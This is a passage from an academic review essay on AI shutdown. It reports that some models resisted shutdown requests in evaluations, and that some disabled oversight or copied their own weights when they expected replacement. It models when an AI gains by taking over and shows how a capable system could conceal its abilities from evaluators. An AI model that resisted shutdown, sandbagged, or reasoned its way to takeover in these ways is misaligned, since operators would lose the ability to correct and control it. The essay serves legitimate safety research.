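| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, a low rate of non-compliance may only mean that a model stops for anyone who asks. Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the unauthorised ones. Fable 5 ignored almost every unauthorised request but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Once it could check signatures, it obeyed every genuine request on Terminal-Bench. Much of the apparent resistance in an unsigned test may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is asking.

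Doubt about whether the request is genuine doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses, or less than 1% of all responses, came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine. Some of these cases may also be harmless. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a recorded reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action.

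A separate model sorted the reasons the tested models gave. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in these cases. Another 22.0% prioritised the task. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and 14.4% said the work was nearly finished. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% for the earliest requests to 6.1% for the latest. Biyani and colleagues don't treat the stated reasons as proof of what caused the behaviour.

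In all three sources, models complied most often when the request said that the team making it had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. This would be expected if models keep going in order to finish a task, because cancellation removes the reason to finish. A preference for staying on for its own sake would give them no reason to treat this message differently. The pattern fits the coffee argument, and it also suggests that these models keep going mostly to finish the task.

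Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat it was 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results are therefore probably the best guide to ordinary use, at least for coding. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply 6.1% of the time, Kimi 1.8% and DeepSeek 1.7%, and the other four models always complied.

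Thorstad's description fits most of these models well, since they stop when a trusted operator clearly asks. But the trials begin only after the request is made, so they test the first of Thornley's requirements and not the second. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. The goals in their trials also came from the task instructions, while Thornley is also concerned about goals that a system picks up in training without anyone intending it. Biyani and colleagues propose running the same trials on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals, and giving models a chance to influence whether a request is sent.

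## Shutting a system down before it can resist

A system that would rather stay on has a reason to act before anyone asks it to stop. An operator who foresees this has a reason to switch the system off first, even if it has done nothing wrong. Each side's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do.

### What a takeover is worth

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models this situation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities or better across most tasks. The system has its own aim and can either keep working under its operator or take control permanently.

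It earns a reward r for every step it runs, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much. As long as the operator is in control, there is a probability p at each step that the operator shuts the system down for good. Cooperating is therefore worth

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Taking over has a one-off cost C and uses up the first step, but the system then earns r at every later step with no risk of shutdown:

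−C + γr / (1 − γ).

The *confrontation incentive* is the value of taking over minus the value of cooperating. If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and C is 3, taking over is worth 6. If p is 0.1, cooperating is worth 5.26 and the incentive is 0.74. If p is 0.05, cooperating is worth 6.90 and the incentive is −0.90. The incentive changes sign when p is about 0.074.

Whether a system gains by taking over depends heavily on its patience, measured by the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, a system facing a 1% risk of shutdown per step gains if the penalty for taking over is less than 48.75 times the reward for one step. If γ is 0.5 or less, the system never gains, however likely shutdown is.

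Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If takeovers can fail, and failure leaves the system with nothing, the system in the first example needs about a 92% chance of success before fighting is worthwhile at p = 0.1. Even the patient system needs about 52% if C is 1. Success also means permanent escape from everyone who could switch the system off, so a maintenance agent that disabled the hospital's switch but not its supplier's would not have succeeded.

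### Trust or preempt

Saklakov then makes the operator a player. The operator can trust the system and let it run, or *preempt*, which means trying to shut it down before it causes trouble. The system can cooperate or fight. The operator's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | System cooperates | System fights |
|---|---|---|
| Operator trusts | High, high | Very low, value of taking over |
| Operator preempts | Moderate, 0 | Low, low |

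Suppose the confrontation incentive is positive and both sides know it. If the operator trusts the system, the system does better by fighting. The operator foresees this and preempts, because preempting gives it a low payoff, while trusting a system that fights gives it a very low one. The system then fights too, provided that resisting gives it a payoff above 0. Trust and cooperation are therefore not an equilibrium, and the two sides end up in conflict. If the incentive is negative, a trusted system does best by cooperating and the operator does best by trusting a cooperating system, so peace is an equilibrium.

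Saklakov states the result for an incentive of zero or more, but at zero it needs an extra assumption. A system that gains nothing by fighting has no reason to abandon cooperation, so peace still meets the usual definition of an equilibrium. Peace fails only if the indifferent system chooses to fight, or if the operator won't rely on an indifferent system to cooperate.

The formula for cooperating also doesn't match the table, because it includes the risk p that the operator shuts the system down, while in the table a trusting operator lets it run. If trusting meant never shutting the system down, p would be 0 and the confrontation incentive would be −C − r, which is negative for every system in the model. The theorem's warning therefore applies to an operator who trusts the system today but may still switch it off later. Almost every real operator is in that position, and should be. If the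 hospital promised never to stop its agent, it would give up the safeguard of shutting it down if the log gave it reason to.

### Two equilibria

A negative confrontation incentive allows peace but doesn't guarantee it. Consider these payoffs, again with the operator's first:

| | System cooperates | System fights |
|---|---|---|
| Operator trusts | 10, 10 | −40, 6 |
| Operator preempts | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

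The system's payoffs of 10 and 6 come from the earlier example with p set at 0, so its confrontation incentive is −4. Trust and cooperation are an equilibrium, because the system would fall from 10 to 6 by fighting and the operator from 10 to 0 by preempting. Preempting and fighting are also an equilibrium, because an operator who expects a fight gets −10 by preempting and −40 by trusting, while a system that expects a shutdown gets 2 by fighting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or stag hunt, in which both sides prefer peace but each wants to keep it only if the other is likely to.

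The equilibrium they reach depends on what each side expects the other to do. If the operator thinks the system will fight with probability q, trusting is worth 10 − 50q and preempting is worth −10q, so the operator preempts once q exceeds 1/4. If the system thinks the operator will preempt with probability s, cooperating is worth 10 − 10s and fighting is worth 6 − 4s, so the system fights once s exceeds 2/3. A false rumour could therefore start a conflict that neither side wants, and the conflict would then seem to confirm the rumour.

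Reducing the operator's loss from shutdown can make this worse. Suppose the hospital buys a standby system that adds 8 to the operator's payoff whenever it preempts. The operator now preempts once q exceeds 1/20. An operator who puts the chance of a fight at 10% would have trusted the AI system before the purchase but will now preempt. An AI system that knows this will fight, though it would have cooperated before. In Saklakov's formula, this change raises p, which makes cooperating worth less.

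Making shutdown less harmful to the system has the opposite effect. If a preemptive shutdown is only a pause, the system's payoff from cooperating might be 3 instead of 0, which is more than the 2 it gets by fighting. It then cooperates whatever it expects the other side to do, and the hostile equilibrium disappears. This depends on the system believing that someone will restart it.

### Contracts between people and AI systems

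Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using the law to change the payoffs. Peter Salib is a legal scholar and Simon Goldstein a philosopher. They start from a worse situation, in which AI systems are property and each side can either ignore the other or attack. An attack by people includes shutting the systems down or retraining them, and an attack by the systems means permanently disempowering people. The payoffs, with people's first, are:

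| | AI systems ignore people | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore AI systems | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| People attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

People and AI systems face a *prisoner's dilemma* here. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the systems with legal penalties doesn't help, because they already expect the worst that people can do to them.

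A right not to be deleted or reprogrammed could avert mutual attack, but only for some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein model the right as a payment t from people to a system that obeys while they exploit it. Mutual attack gives the system 1,000, so it obeys only if t is above 1,000. People must also prefer exploiting the system to leaving it alone, because a system left alone would do best to attack. Exploiting it gives them 5,000 − t and leaving it alone gives them 3,000, so t must be below 2,000. A payment of 1,500 works. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no payment would work, because t would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999.

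Such a right is also hard to trust, because people give something up each time they honour it. A system that expects them to withdraw it later faces the prisoner's dilemma again.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongful harm. The contracts they have in mind are ordinary exchanges, such as computing time for a new vaccine. Each exchange benefits both sides, and courts can enforce it. They don't propose a contract in which both sides promise not to attack, because the victim of a breach might have no court left to go to. If an exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001, which is more than a successful attack. Both sides then have a reason to keep the peace so they can keep trading.

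Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This is reasonable support for the idea that trade encourages peace, but neither side in either case could copy itself or rapidly outgrow the other.

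They acknowledge that their final game is another assurance game. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so the rights work only if each side expects the other to trade. They argue that passing the law would help create that expectation by showing that people intended to cooperate.

### Objections to the proposal

Whether trading is worth more than attacking depends on how much a side values future gains. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a note that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But with a discount factor γ, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that is 300, compared with 5,000 from attacking. Trading is worth more only if γ is above 0.9994. They intend the figures only as illustrations, and larger gains from each exchange would lower this threshold. Still, a side that is impatient, or thinks the trading may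 soon end, could prefer to attack.

The proposal would also limit an operator's freedom to delete a system on weak evidence, such as a log like the hospital's, because the system could sue over its intentional destruction. The company that owns the system, which now keeps everything the system produces, would lose part of that income, while everyone would benefit from the lower risk of conflict. Salib and Goldstein's model doesn't capture this difference because it treats people as a single player. They do think that some rights, namely those to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy, would probably make people less safe.

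Trade prevents conflict only while AI systems need something from people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, studies a bargain over a fixed stock of resources. If an AI doesn't care about people and could produce a fraction θ of its full output without them, it will give up at most a share 1 − θ of the resources for their help. Suppose people need a 20% share to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI can produce 70% of its output alone, it will give up as much as 30%, so a bargain that leaves people better off is possible. If it can produce 85% alone, it will give up at most 15%, and no such bargain exists. People might still secure a large enough share if they could destroy enough of the AI's output when bargaining failed. But the more an AI can produce, the less a given amount of damage matters to it.

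Salib and Goldstein answer that people may have something to sell long after AI systems surpass them at every task, because of the economic principle of *comparative advantage*. An AI that searches for prime numbers, for example, always has a use for more computing power, so it may pay people to maintain its servers instead of using its own resources. Mohseni accepts that people would add something, but points out that it must also be worth more than the land, food and energy they need. The two papers are partly about different outcomes, since a bargain can be peaceful and still leave people poorer. But Salib and Goldstein agree that the rights they propose would do little good if comparative advantage ran out. Whether it will is an open question. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI systems will become more independent as they become more capable.

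### Many systems and many operators

All these models treat the AI side as one planner. Salib and Goldstein defend this by arguing that millions of copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. That may be right for copies of one model, but only if each copy cares about what happens after its own task ends. An agent that cares only about tonight's patches would gain little from a future free of human control. Saklakov conjectures that, among several different systems, a single one with an incentive to take over could be enough to destabilise the peace.

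The operator also consists of several decision-makers. The hospital, the supplier and a regulator may each be able to stop the agent, and they may disagree about whether to trust it. A promise from one of them does little to lower the risk that the others will shut the agent down. Salib and Goldstein add that the company deciding on a shutdown gets most of the benefit, while any retaliation could harm everyone.

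### Expecting to be switched off

Salib and Goldstein think AI systems will expect to be shut down because software companies routinely retire old products. An owner whose system shares 40% of the owner's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. This is plausible, but a system has a motive to resist only if retirement would set back a goal it still has.

Salib and Goldstein cite evaluations in which models expected to be replaced by systems with different goals as evidence that systems already resist. Some models tried to disable their oversight or to copy to another server what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). Salib and Goldstein describe one of these studies as finding such behaviour when it served objectives the models had in that context, so that study shows what a model may do for an assigned goal. The shutdown tests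 in the previous section mostly found that models complied when a trusted operator asked clearly. Neither set of tests shows that a system would attack first because it expected to be switched off.

### Games that continue

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that a game with one turn each is too simple for relations between people and AI. Repetition gives each side future trade to lose, which is why Salib and Goldstein rely on it. But their result holds only if nobody knows when the last round will come. If a system knows that its operator will retire it on 31 December, it has no future trade to protect on that day. The operator can foresee this and has a reason to act on the 30th, which gives the system a reason to act even earlier.

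The balance of power may also change between rounds. In Mohseni's two-period version, people can halt development of a more capable, more independent AI, and do so if they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than the present one. This can leave both sides worse off than a fair later bargain would. A binding promise by the AI would prevent this, but someone would have to enforce it against an AI that might by then outthink them. Mohseni therefore recommends setting up such commitments while people can still halt development.

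Potapov (*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, 2026) argues that the passage of time can also make peace more likely. He objects that Saklakov holds the risk of shutdown and the losses from fighting constant, and gives the system only two options. A system could instead cooperate while it gradually builds its own industry in space. Early on, fighting would cut it off from factories on Earth that it still needed. Later, it would face less risk of shutdown and so have less reason to fight. His argument is qualitative, and he acknowledges that neither side may be able to make its promises credible. An operator who saw the system becoming less dependent would also have Mohseni's reason to halt it early.

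### Intentions the operator cannot check

Saklakov's equilibrium requires each side to know the other's incentives. He doubts that an operator could calculate them, because finding the best plan for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings is intractable in general. But operators only need enough evidence that the incentive is well below zero, not its exact value. Limits on what the system can reach may provide some of that evidence by making a takeover likely to fail.

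In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein expects poor information to make conflict between people and AI especially likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. His proposed remedies include better measurement and a cap on increases in capability.

A capability evaluation can fail if its result decides whether a system is switched off. Mohseni considers an operator who would halt any system known to be highly capable, which gives a capable system a reason to appear weak. If continuing to run is worth 10 to the system and the evaluation detects concealment 40% of the time, the system conceals its ability whenever doing so lowers its payoff by less than 6. As long as highly capable systems are not too common, they all do this and the operator learns nothing from the evaluation. The operator also can't treat concealment as a sign of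 bad intentions, because a well-meaning system that valued continuing to run would conceal its ability too.

Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt a system shouldn't depend on capability alone. The hospital could use its log, which records conduct, to stop any agent that enters machines without permission. Under this rule, a capable agent would have no reason to look weak, though an agent that had broken the rule would have a reason to alter the log.

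## Weighing reasons for and against shutdown in an argumentation framework

If the hospital has a rule of stopping any agent that enters machines without permission, someone has to decide whether this agent did so. The log is a reason to think it did, but there may be an objection to that reason and a reply to the objection. Argumentation frameworks are a way to work out which of these arguments to accept. Nobody appears to have published one for the decision to switch off an AI system, so the hospital framework below applies general methods to a new case.

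Suppose the operator has heard four arguments:

- A: Leave the agent on, because the patch it is about to install closes a security hole.
- B: Switch the agent off, because the log shows that it exceeded its permission.
- C: The log entry came from an authorised test.
- D: The authorisation had expired before the test took place.

A and B attack each other, because the operator cannot follow both. C attacks B, D attacks C, and nothing attacks D.

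### Dung's definitions

Dung writes an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where attacks is a set of ordered pairs of arguments from the set AR. For the hospital, AR = {A, B, C, D} and attacks = {(A, B), (B, A), (C, B), (D, C)}, where (C, B) means that C attacks B. A set of arguments attacks an argument if at least one of its members does. The other definitions follow from these, with S standing for any set of arguments:

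| Term | Definition | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free | No argument in S attacks an argument in S | {A, C} and {B, D}, but not {A, B} |
| Acceptable with respect to S | S attacks every argument that attacks this one | B with respect to {B, D}, but not with respect to {B} |
| Admissible | S is conflict-free, and each of its members is acceptable with respect to S | {B, D}, but not {B}, which has no answer to C |
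| Preferred extension | An admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set | {A, D} and {B, D} |
| Stable extension | A conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it | {A, D} and {B, D} |
| Grounded extension | The smallest set that contains exactly the arguments acceptable with respect to it | {D} |

The word "smallest" matters in the last definition because the set {A, D} also contains exactly the arguments that are acceptable with respect to that set. A is acceptable there only because A itself attacks B. No argument in the grounded extension can rely on itself for its defence in this way.

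### Finding the grounded extension

For a finite framework, the operator can find the grounded extension by labelling the arguments. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader, gives the two conditions behind the method: an argument is "in" exactly when all its attackers are "out", and "out" exactly when at least one attacker is "in". The procedure is:

1. Label an argument "in" if all its attackers are "out". An argument that has no attackers qualifies immediately.
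2. Label an argument "out" if an argument that is "in" attacks it.
3. Repeat both steps until they add no more labels.

The arguments labelled "in" are the grounded extension, and any without a label are undecided.

Suppose first that nobody has noticed the expiry date, so D is missing. C has no attackers, so it is in. C attacks B, so B is out. B was the only attacker of A, so A is in. The grounded extension is {A, C}, which is also the only preferred and the only stable extension, and the agent stays on. C *reinstates* A by defeating B. Dung's example of a dispute between two countries at war has the same structure.

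If we now add D, it is in because it has no attackers, and C is out because D attacks it. The procedure then stops, because A can't be in until B is out, and B can't be in until A is out. The grounded extension is therefore {D}.

D defeats the only objection to the log, which returns B to the standoff with A that existed before anyone mentioned a test. This isn't enough to establish the case for switching off.

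In Prakken's terms, D is *justified* because it belongs to the grounded extension, C is *overruled* because a justified argument attacks it, and A and B are *defensible* because they are neither justified nor overruled. A defensible argument can still keep others from being justified. Prakken calls an argument that does this a zombie argument, because it is neither alive nor quite dead. Suppose someone proposes that the agent should run tonight's backup, and the only objection, which comes from B, is that the agent may be switched off by then. The proposal is then undecided too.

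### Two defensible decisions

The preferred extensions {A, D} and {B, D} are the two positions an operator could defend against every attack in the framework. One supports leaving the agent on and the other supports switching it off, and Dung's definitions provide no basis for choosing between them. The operator could break the tie by ranking the values behind A and B, or by adopting a default rule for unresolved cases.

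The tie arises because A and B attack each other. Dung proves that a framework without an infinite chain of attacks has exactly one extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable. In a finite framework, an infinite chain requires a cycle, and the only cycle here is the one between A and B. A cycle doesn't always produce a tie. This one existed before D was added, but C, which is outside the cycle, determined the outcome.

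The operator may be able to draw some conclusions without settling the tie. If the agent installs the patch, the network will go down for a few minutes, so the ward staff need a warning. If the operator switches the agent off, nobody will be maintaining the network overnight, so the staff need a warning then too. Each preferred extension now contains a different argument for warning the staff, and the grounded extension contains neither argument. Prakken calls the shared conclusion a floating conclusion, and regards it as justified in a different sense from one that rests on a justified argument. The hospital should clearly send the warning, but an operator who consulted only the grounded extension would miss that conclusion.

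One drawback of stable extensions is that a framework may not have any. Suppose the hospital also has three monitoring tools, each of which reports that the next one in a circle is faulty. If the first report is in, the second is out, so the third is in, which forces the first out. The whole framework therefore has no stable extension, even though the monitors have nothing to do with the patch. The preferred extensions are still {A, D} and {B, D}. Dung gives a similar example, a love triangle in a problem about arranging marriages, and argues that a framework without a stable extension need not contain a mistake. Preferred extensions are the safer choice for a hospital that has to decide tonight, because every framework has at least one.

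### Undermining, rebutting and undercutting

Prakken distinguishes three kinds of attack by the part of the argument they target. *Undermining* denies a premise, as when a technician says that the log entry belongs to another agent. *Rebutting* supports the opposite conclusion; A and B rebut each other. *Undercutting* gives a reason why the premise doesn't support the conclusion in this case, without denying either, as when someone objects that the logging tool marks every access during a test as a breach.

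Rebutting and undercutting work only against *defeasible* steps, where the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, as when we infer a breach from a log entry. If a step is deductive, anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise.

C rebuts the claim that there was a breach if it means that the agent was authorised and so stayed within its permission. If it means only that an entry made during a test is no evidence of a breach, C is an undercutter.

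The difference between rebutting and undercutting matters in ASPIC+, a system for arguments with internal structure that Prakken describes in detail. Its users can rank arguments by strength. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if its target ranks strictly higher, while an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of rank. Suppose the hospital trusts its log more than the colleague who remembers a test. If C is a rebuttal, it fails, and the conclusion that there was a breach stands. If C is an undercutter, it succeeds, and the case for switching off fails even though the hospital trusts the colleague less than the log.

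If C were a rebuttal and the log and the colleague ranked equally, C and the argument from the log to the breach would instead attack each other, and the grounded extension would be empty before anybody mentioned D. The one-way attack from C to B therefore assumes that C is an undercutter, or at least the stronger argument.

### Reasons about facts and reasons about actions

C and D are *epistemic* arguments, which support a belief about what happened. A is a *practical* argument, which supports doing something. B combines the two, with a first step from the log to the claim that the agent exceeded its permission, and a second from that claim to the recommendation to switch the agent off. More evidence may settle the first step, but a person could accept every fact about the log and still reject the second.

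*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) covers both kinds of reasoning in a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot can take six actions, including charging its battery, reminding the patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. It ranks them by how far each satisfies or violates seven duties, using a principle that a program derived from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions. Liao and colleagues translate this process into arguments that give reasons for the robot's choice, and add epistemic arguments to detect inconsistencies in the robot's beliefs.

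In *assumption-based argumentation*, an argument derives a claim from rules and assumptions. Each assumption has a *contrary*, a statement that counts against it. One argument attacks another when its claim is the contrary of an assumption the other relies on. *Constrained Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with income tax. Anyone with an income must pay tax, assuming they have no exemption. A person whose income is at most 16,000 is exempt, assuming that it is all salary. A foreign income of 10,000 or more counts as other income, which contradicts that assumption. Someone with a salary of 12,000 and a foreign income of 15,000 therefore has to pay, because their foreign income defeats the argument for exemption.

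B, C and D form the same kind of chain. Written out as rules, the hospital's arguments are:

| Conclusion | Grounds | Assumption | Contrary of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its permission | The log records access to machines outside its usual permission | The access had no special authorisation | The access had special authorisation |
| Switch the agent off | The agent exceeded its permission | There is no sufficient reason to leave it on | Leave the agent on |
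| Leave the agent on | The patch closes a security hole | There is no sufficient reason to switch it off | Switch the agent off |
| The access had special authorisation | It was part of an authorised test | The authorisation was still in force | The authorisation had expired |
| The authorisation had expired | Its end date is earlier than the date of the access | None | None |

The first rule alone supports an argument, B₁, that the agent exceeded its permission. The full argument B adds the second rule. C attacks both B₁ and B, because both assume that the access had no special authorisation. A attacks only B, because a useful patch is no evidence about what the agent accessed.

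In the new labelling, D is still in and C is still out. C is the only attacker of B₁, so B₁ is in, while A and B still have no label. (Each assumption is also an argument for itself, but this doesn't affect the result.) The grounded extension therefore contains B₁ and D. On these arguments, the operator should accept that the agent exceeded its permission, and the only open question is whether to switch it off for that reason. The framework with four arguments couldn't show this because it represented B as a single point.

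Prakken contrasts *sceptical* reasoning, which accepts only what is justified, with *credulous* reasoning, which picks one defensible position and acts on it. He thinks a judge should decide whether a suspect is guilty by sceptical reasoning, while a software agent with two conflicting goals may reason credulously to achieve at least one of them. In the hospital, deciding whether there was a breach is like the judge's task, and B₁ is justified. Sceptical reasoning doesn't settle what to do about the agent, but the operator still has to act, even if that means letting the agent carry on. Credulous reasoning would allow either choice, but picking one at random seems a poor way to decide about a hospital network, so the operator needs another way to break the tie.

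The rules also make unstated assumptions easier to notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that switching a system off works only if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The rule for switching off should therefore include the assumption that doing so would stop whatever the agent was doing. Suppose the agent has already started a process on the supplier's server. An argument that this process would continue after the agent was switched off attacks B but not B₁. If nobody can answer that argument, B is out and A is in.

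That would be a strange reason to leave the agent running, since A has won only because the operator has considered two options and one of them doesn't work. The hospital may need to disconnect the supplier's server as well, but the framework doesn't include that option until somebody adds it. A proposal to pause the agent raises a similar difficulty. It would attack A and B, and they would attack it. There would then be three defensible positions instead of two, and Dung's definitions don't favour a compromise.

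The operator can also choose where to put the expiry date. De Angelis and colleagues allow rules to contain variables and numerical conditions, so a single rule can cover any machine and any date. Instead of assuming that an authorisation is still in force, the operator could write that an access had authorisation if its date was no later than the authorisation's end date. With the dates in this example, nobody could then construct C, so D would have nothing to attack, and the breach would stand as before. The two versions differ when nobody can find the end date, because the assumption holds until someone shows otherwise, while the condition has to be established first.

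### Comparison with expected utility

Installing the patch without asking has an expected utility of 5. A patch certain to be worth 5 would have the same expected utility, and neither figure records the log. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the operator's decision depends only on U, the value of the action, and not on the reasons for that value.

The framework keeps those reasons visible and shows which fact would change the result. If a colleague finds that somebody renewed the authorisation, this new argument is in and D is out. C is then in again, B₁ and B are out, and A is in. One telephone call about the renewal could therefore settle the matter, while another hour studying the patch might not. Decision theory can also put a value on such a call, but only once the operator has a probability for the renewal and a figure for the harm a breach might cause.

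Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, argue that maximising expected utility can be the wrong way to decide. In their example, a hospital robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation. The robot has enough power to help but not to return to its charging station afterwards, and it will probably be needed for several later resuscitations. Expected utility can then favour leaving the patient in order to recharge. Baum and colleagues think the robot should stay, and that even people who disagree shouldn't want hospitals to build robots that leave, because nobody would trust such robots. They propose explicit principles that rule out some actions in advance, with formal argumentation to apply the principles and explain the result.

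The example is a good reason to want some fixed rules, but a weaker reason to use argumentation in particular. A designer could count the loss of trust as a harm, and Baum and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a machine that was a full moral agent and judged actions only by their effects. They argue more convincingly that people who have to justify a decision to others need "more than naked numbers and probabilities". The hospital's operator, for example, may have to explain to a regulator why the agent was still running, or to the doctors why it was switched off.

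The framework leaves out how likely outcomes are and how much they matter. If the patch's chance of working falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the expected utility of installing it falls from 5 to 0, and at 0.5 it is −15, but argument A and its attacks are the same in all three cases. The framework also treats the log the same way however likely or serious further harm is. Suppose the agent's behaviour will lead to further harm with probability q, and this harm would reduce utility by L. Leaving the agent on is then worth 5 − qL, so switching it off is better if qL is more than 5. If q is 0.5, L only has to be above 10, but if q is 0.01, it has to be above 500.

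The strength and number of objections also don't matter. One weak objection that nobody has answered defeats an argument as completely as ten strong ones would.

Users of ASPIC+ can recover some of this by ranking arguments by the reliability of a sensor or the expertise of an adviser. Probabilities can also appear inside arguments. In one of Prakken's examples, two people disagree about whether a newspaper may report a cabinet minister's illness, one appealing to the minister's privacy and the other to the public interest. The first then argues that privacy has priority because the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work, and the second could reply that even a small chance is enough for so important an official. The hospital could discuss the one-in-ten chance of a broken network in the same way, and would have a record of why it thought the chance acceptable. But whether a chance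 is small enough is a judgement about degree, and the framework only records that judgement. If the operator has reliable figures, it makes sense to calculate with them first and put the result into the argument.

### Published methods close to this one

Thorstad reviews arguments and theorems about whether people could shut a system down, not about how to weigh the reasons for doing so. Under *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of checks, developers should identify situations in which a system would have to be partly or completely shut down, compare the consequences of the shutdown with the damage that might follow without it, and document both. The guideline provides no rule for what to do when the reasons conflict.

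*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes a research programme in which people and language models would use formal argumentation to reason together through ethically significant decisions in general. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) presents a working system for people and artificial agents who dispute a right of way. All participants share one framework of possible arguments, such as "I am an ambulance", but they may use an argument only after a check confirms that it is true in the present situation.

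A check of this kind would be useful in the hospital, because Dung's definitions don't test whether an argument's claims are true. Before D counts, somebody should compare the end date on the authorisation with the date in the log. Checking A would be just as sensible, particularly if the agent put it forward. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a form of misbehaviour in which a model argues against shutting down an AI system by raising transition risks, sunk costs or the loss of institutional memory. These sound like ordinary practical concerns, and an argumentation framework treats them the same whoever raises them.

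Raymond and colleagues also tested whether explanations drawn from the framework help people. Participants played a computer game in which they had to avoid colliding with artificial agents, under simpler or more complex rules. Explanations improved their performance significantly more when the rules were more complex. This suggests that a dispute with four arguments may be too small for explanations to help much, although steering through a game isn't much like deciding about a shutdown.

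Under their definition of an explanation, the hospital's two options do differ. An explanation of an argument is an admissible set that contains it and in which every member helps to defend it, directly or through other members. An argument counts as helping to defend itself. The only explanation of A is {A}, because A defends itself against its one attacker. The only explanation of B is {B, D}, because B needs D to defend it against the claim about the test. An operator who leaves the agent on can therefore justify the decision by pointing to the security hole. One who switches it off must also be able to produce the authorisation and show the date it expired.

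## Whose values count, and whether the system's do

In the hospital's framework, argument A is for leaving the agent on to install its patch, and argument B is for switching it off because it exceeded its permission. The two are still tied. To break the tie, the operator has to decide whether keeping the hospital's services running matters more than containing an agent that has exceeded its permission.

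### Hal and Carla

In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon study conflicts of this kind through a well-known ethical puzzle. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die unless he gets more soon. Carla has insulin at home, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house. Coleman thought that Hal may break in and take the insulin but must compensate her. Christie replied that Hal would be justified even if he had no money, because nobody should die of poverty, and concluded that he has no duty to pay even when he can. That last step is doubtful, because an excuse that depends on having no money doesn't obviously cover someone who has some.

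Atkinson and Bench-Capon write every reason for acting in a fixed form: in the present circumstances, someone should perform an action, which will bring about new circumstances, which will achieve a goal, which will promote a value. A *value* here is something like life or liberty, not a number. For example, Hal has no insulin, so he should take Carla's, which will keep him alive and so promote the value of his life. A second form gives reasons to avoid an outcome that would set a value back, such as leaving Carla without insulin she can't afford to replace.

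They add seventeen critical questions for testing such a reason. Argument B fits the form well. The log shows a breach, so the operator should switch the agent off, which will keep it out of any more machines and promote containment. One question is whether another action would promote the same value, since the hospital might only need to withdraw the agent's passwords. Another is whether the action has a side effect that sets back some other value. Argument A is an objection of this kind. The last is whether the other party will do its part, which matters a good deal if the operator can only send a message and the agent has to act on it.

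Bench-Capon's *value-based argumentation framework* extends Dung's framework by recording the value that each argument promotes and adding one or more *audiences*, each of which is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The operator deletes the failed attacks and then works out the extensions in the usual way.

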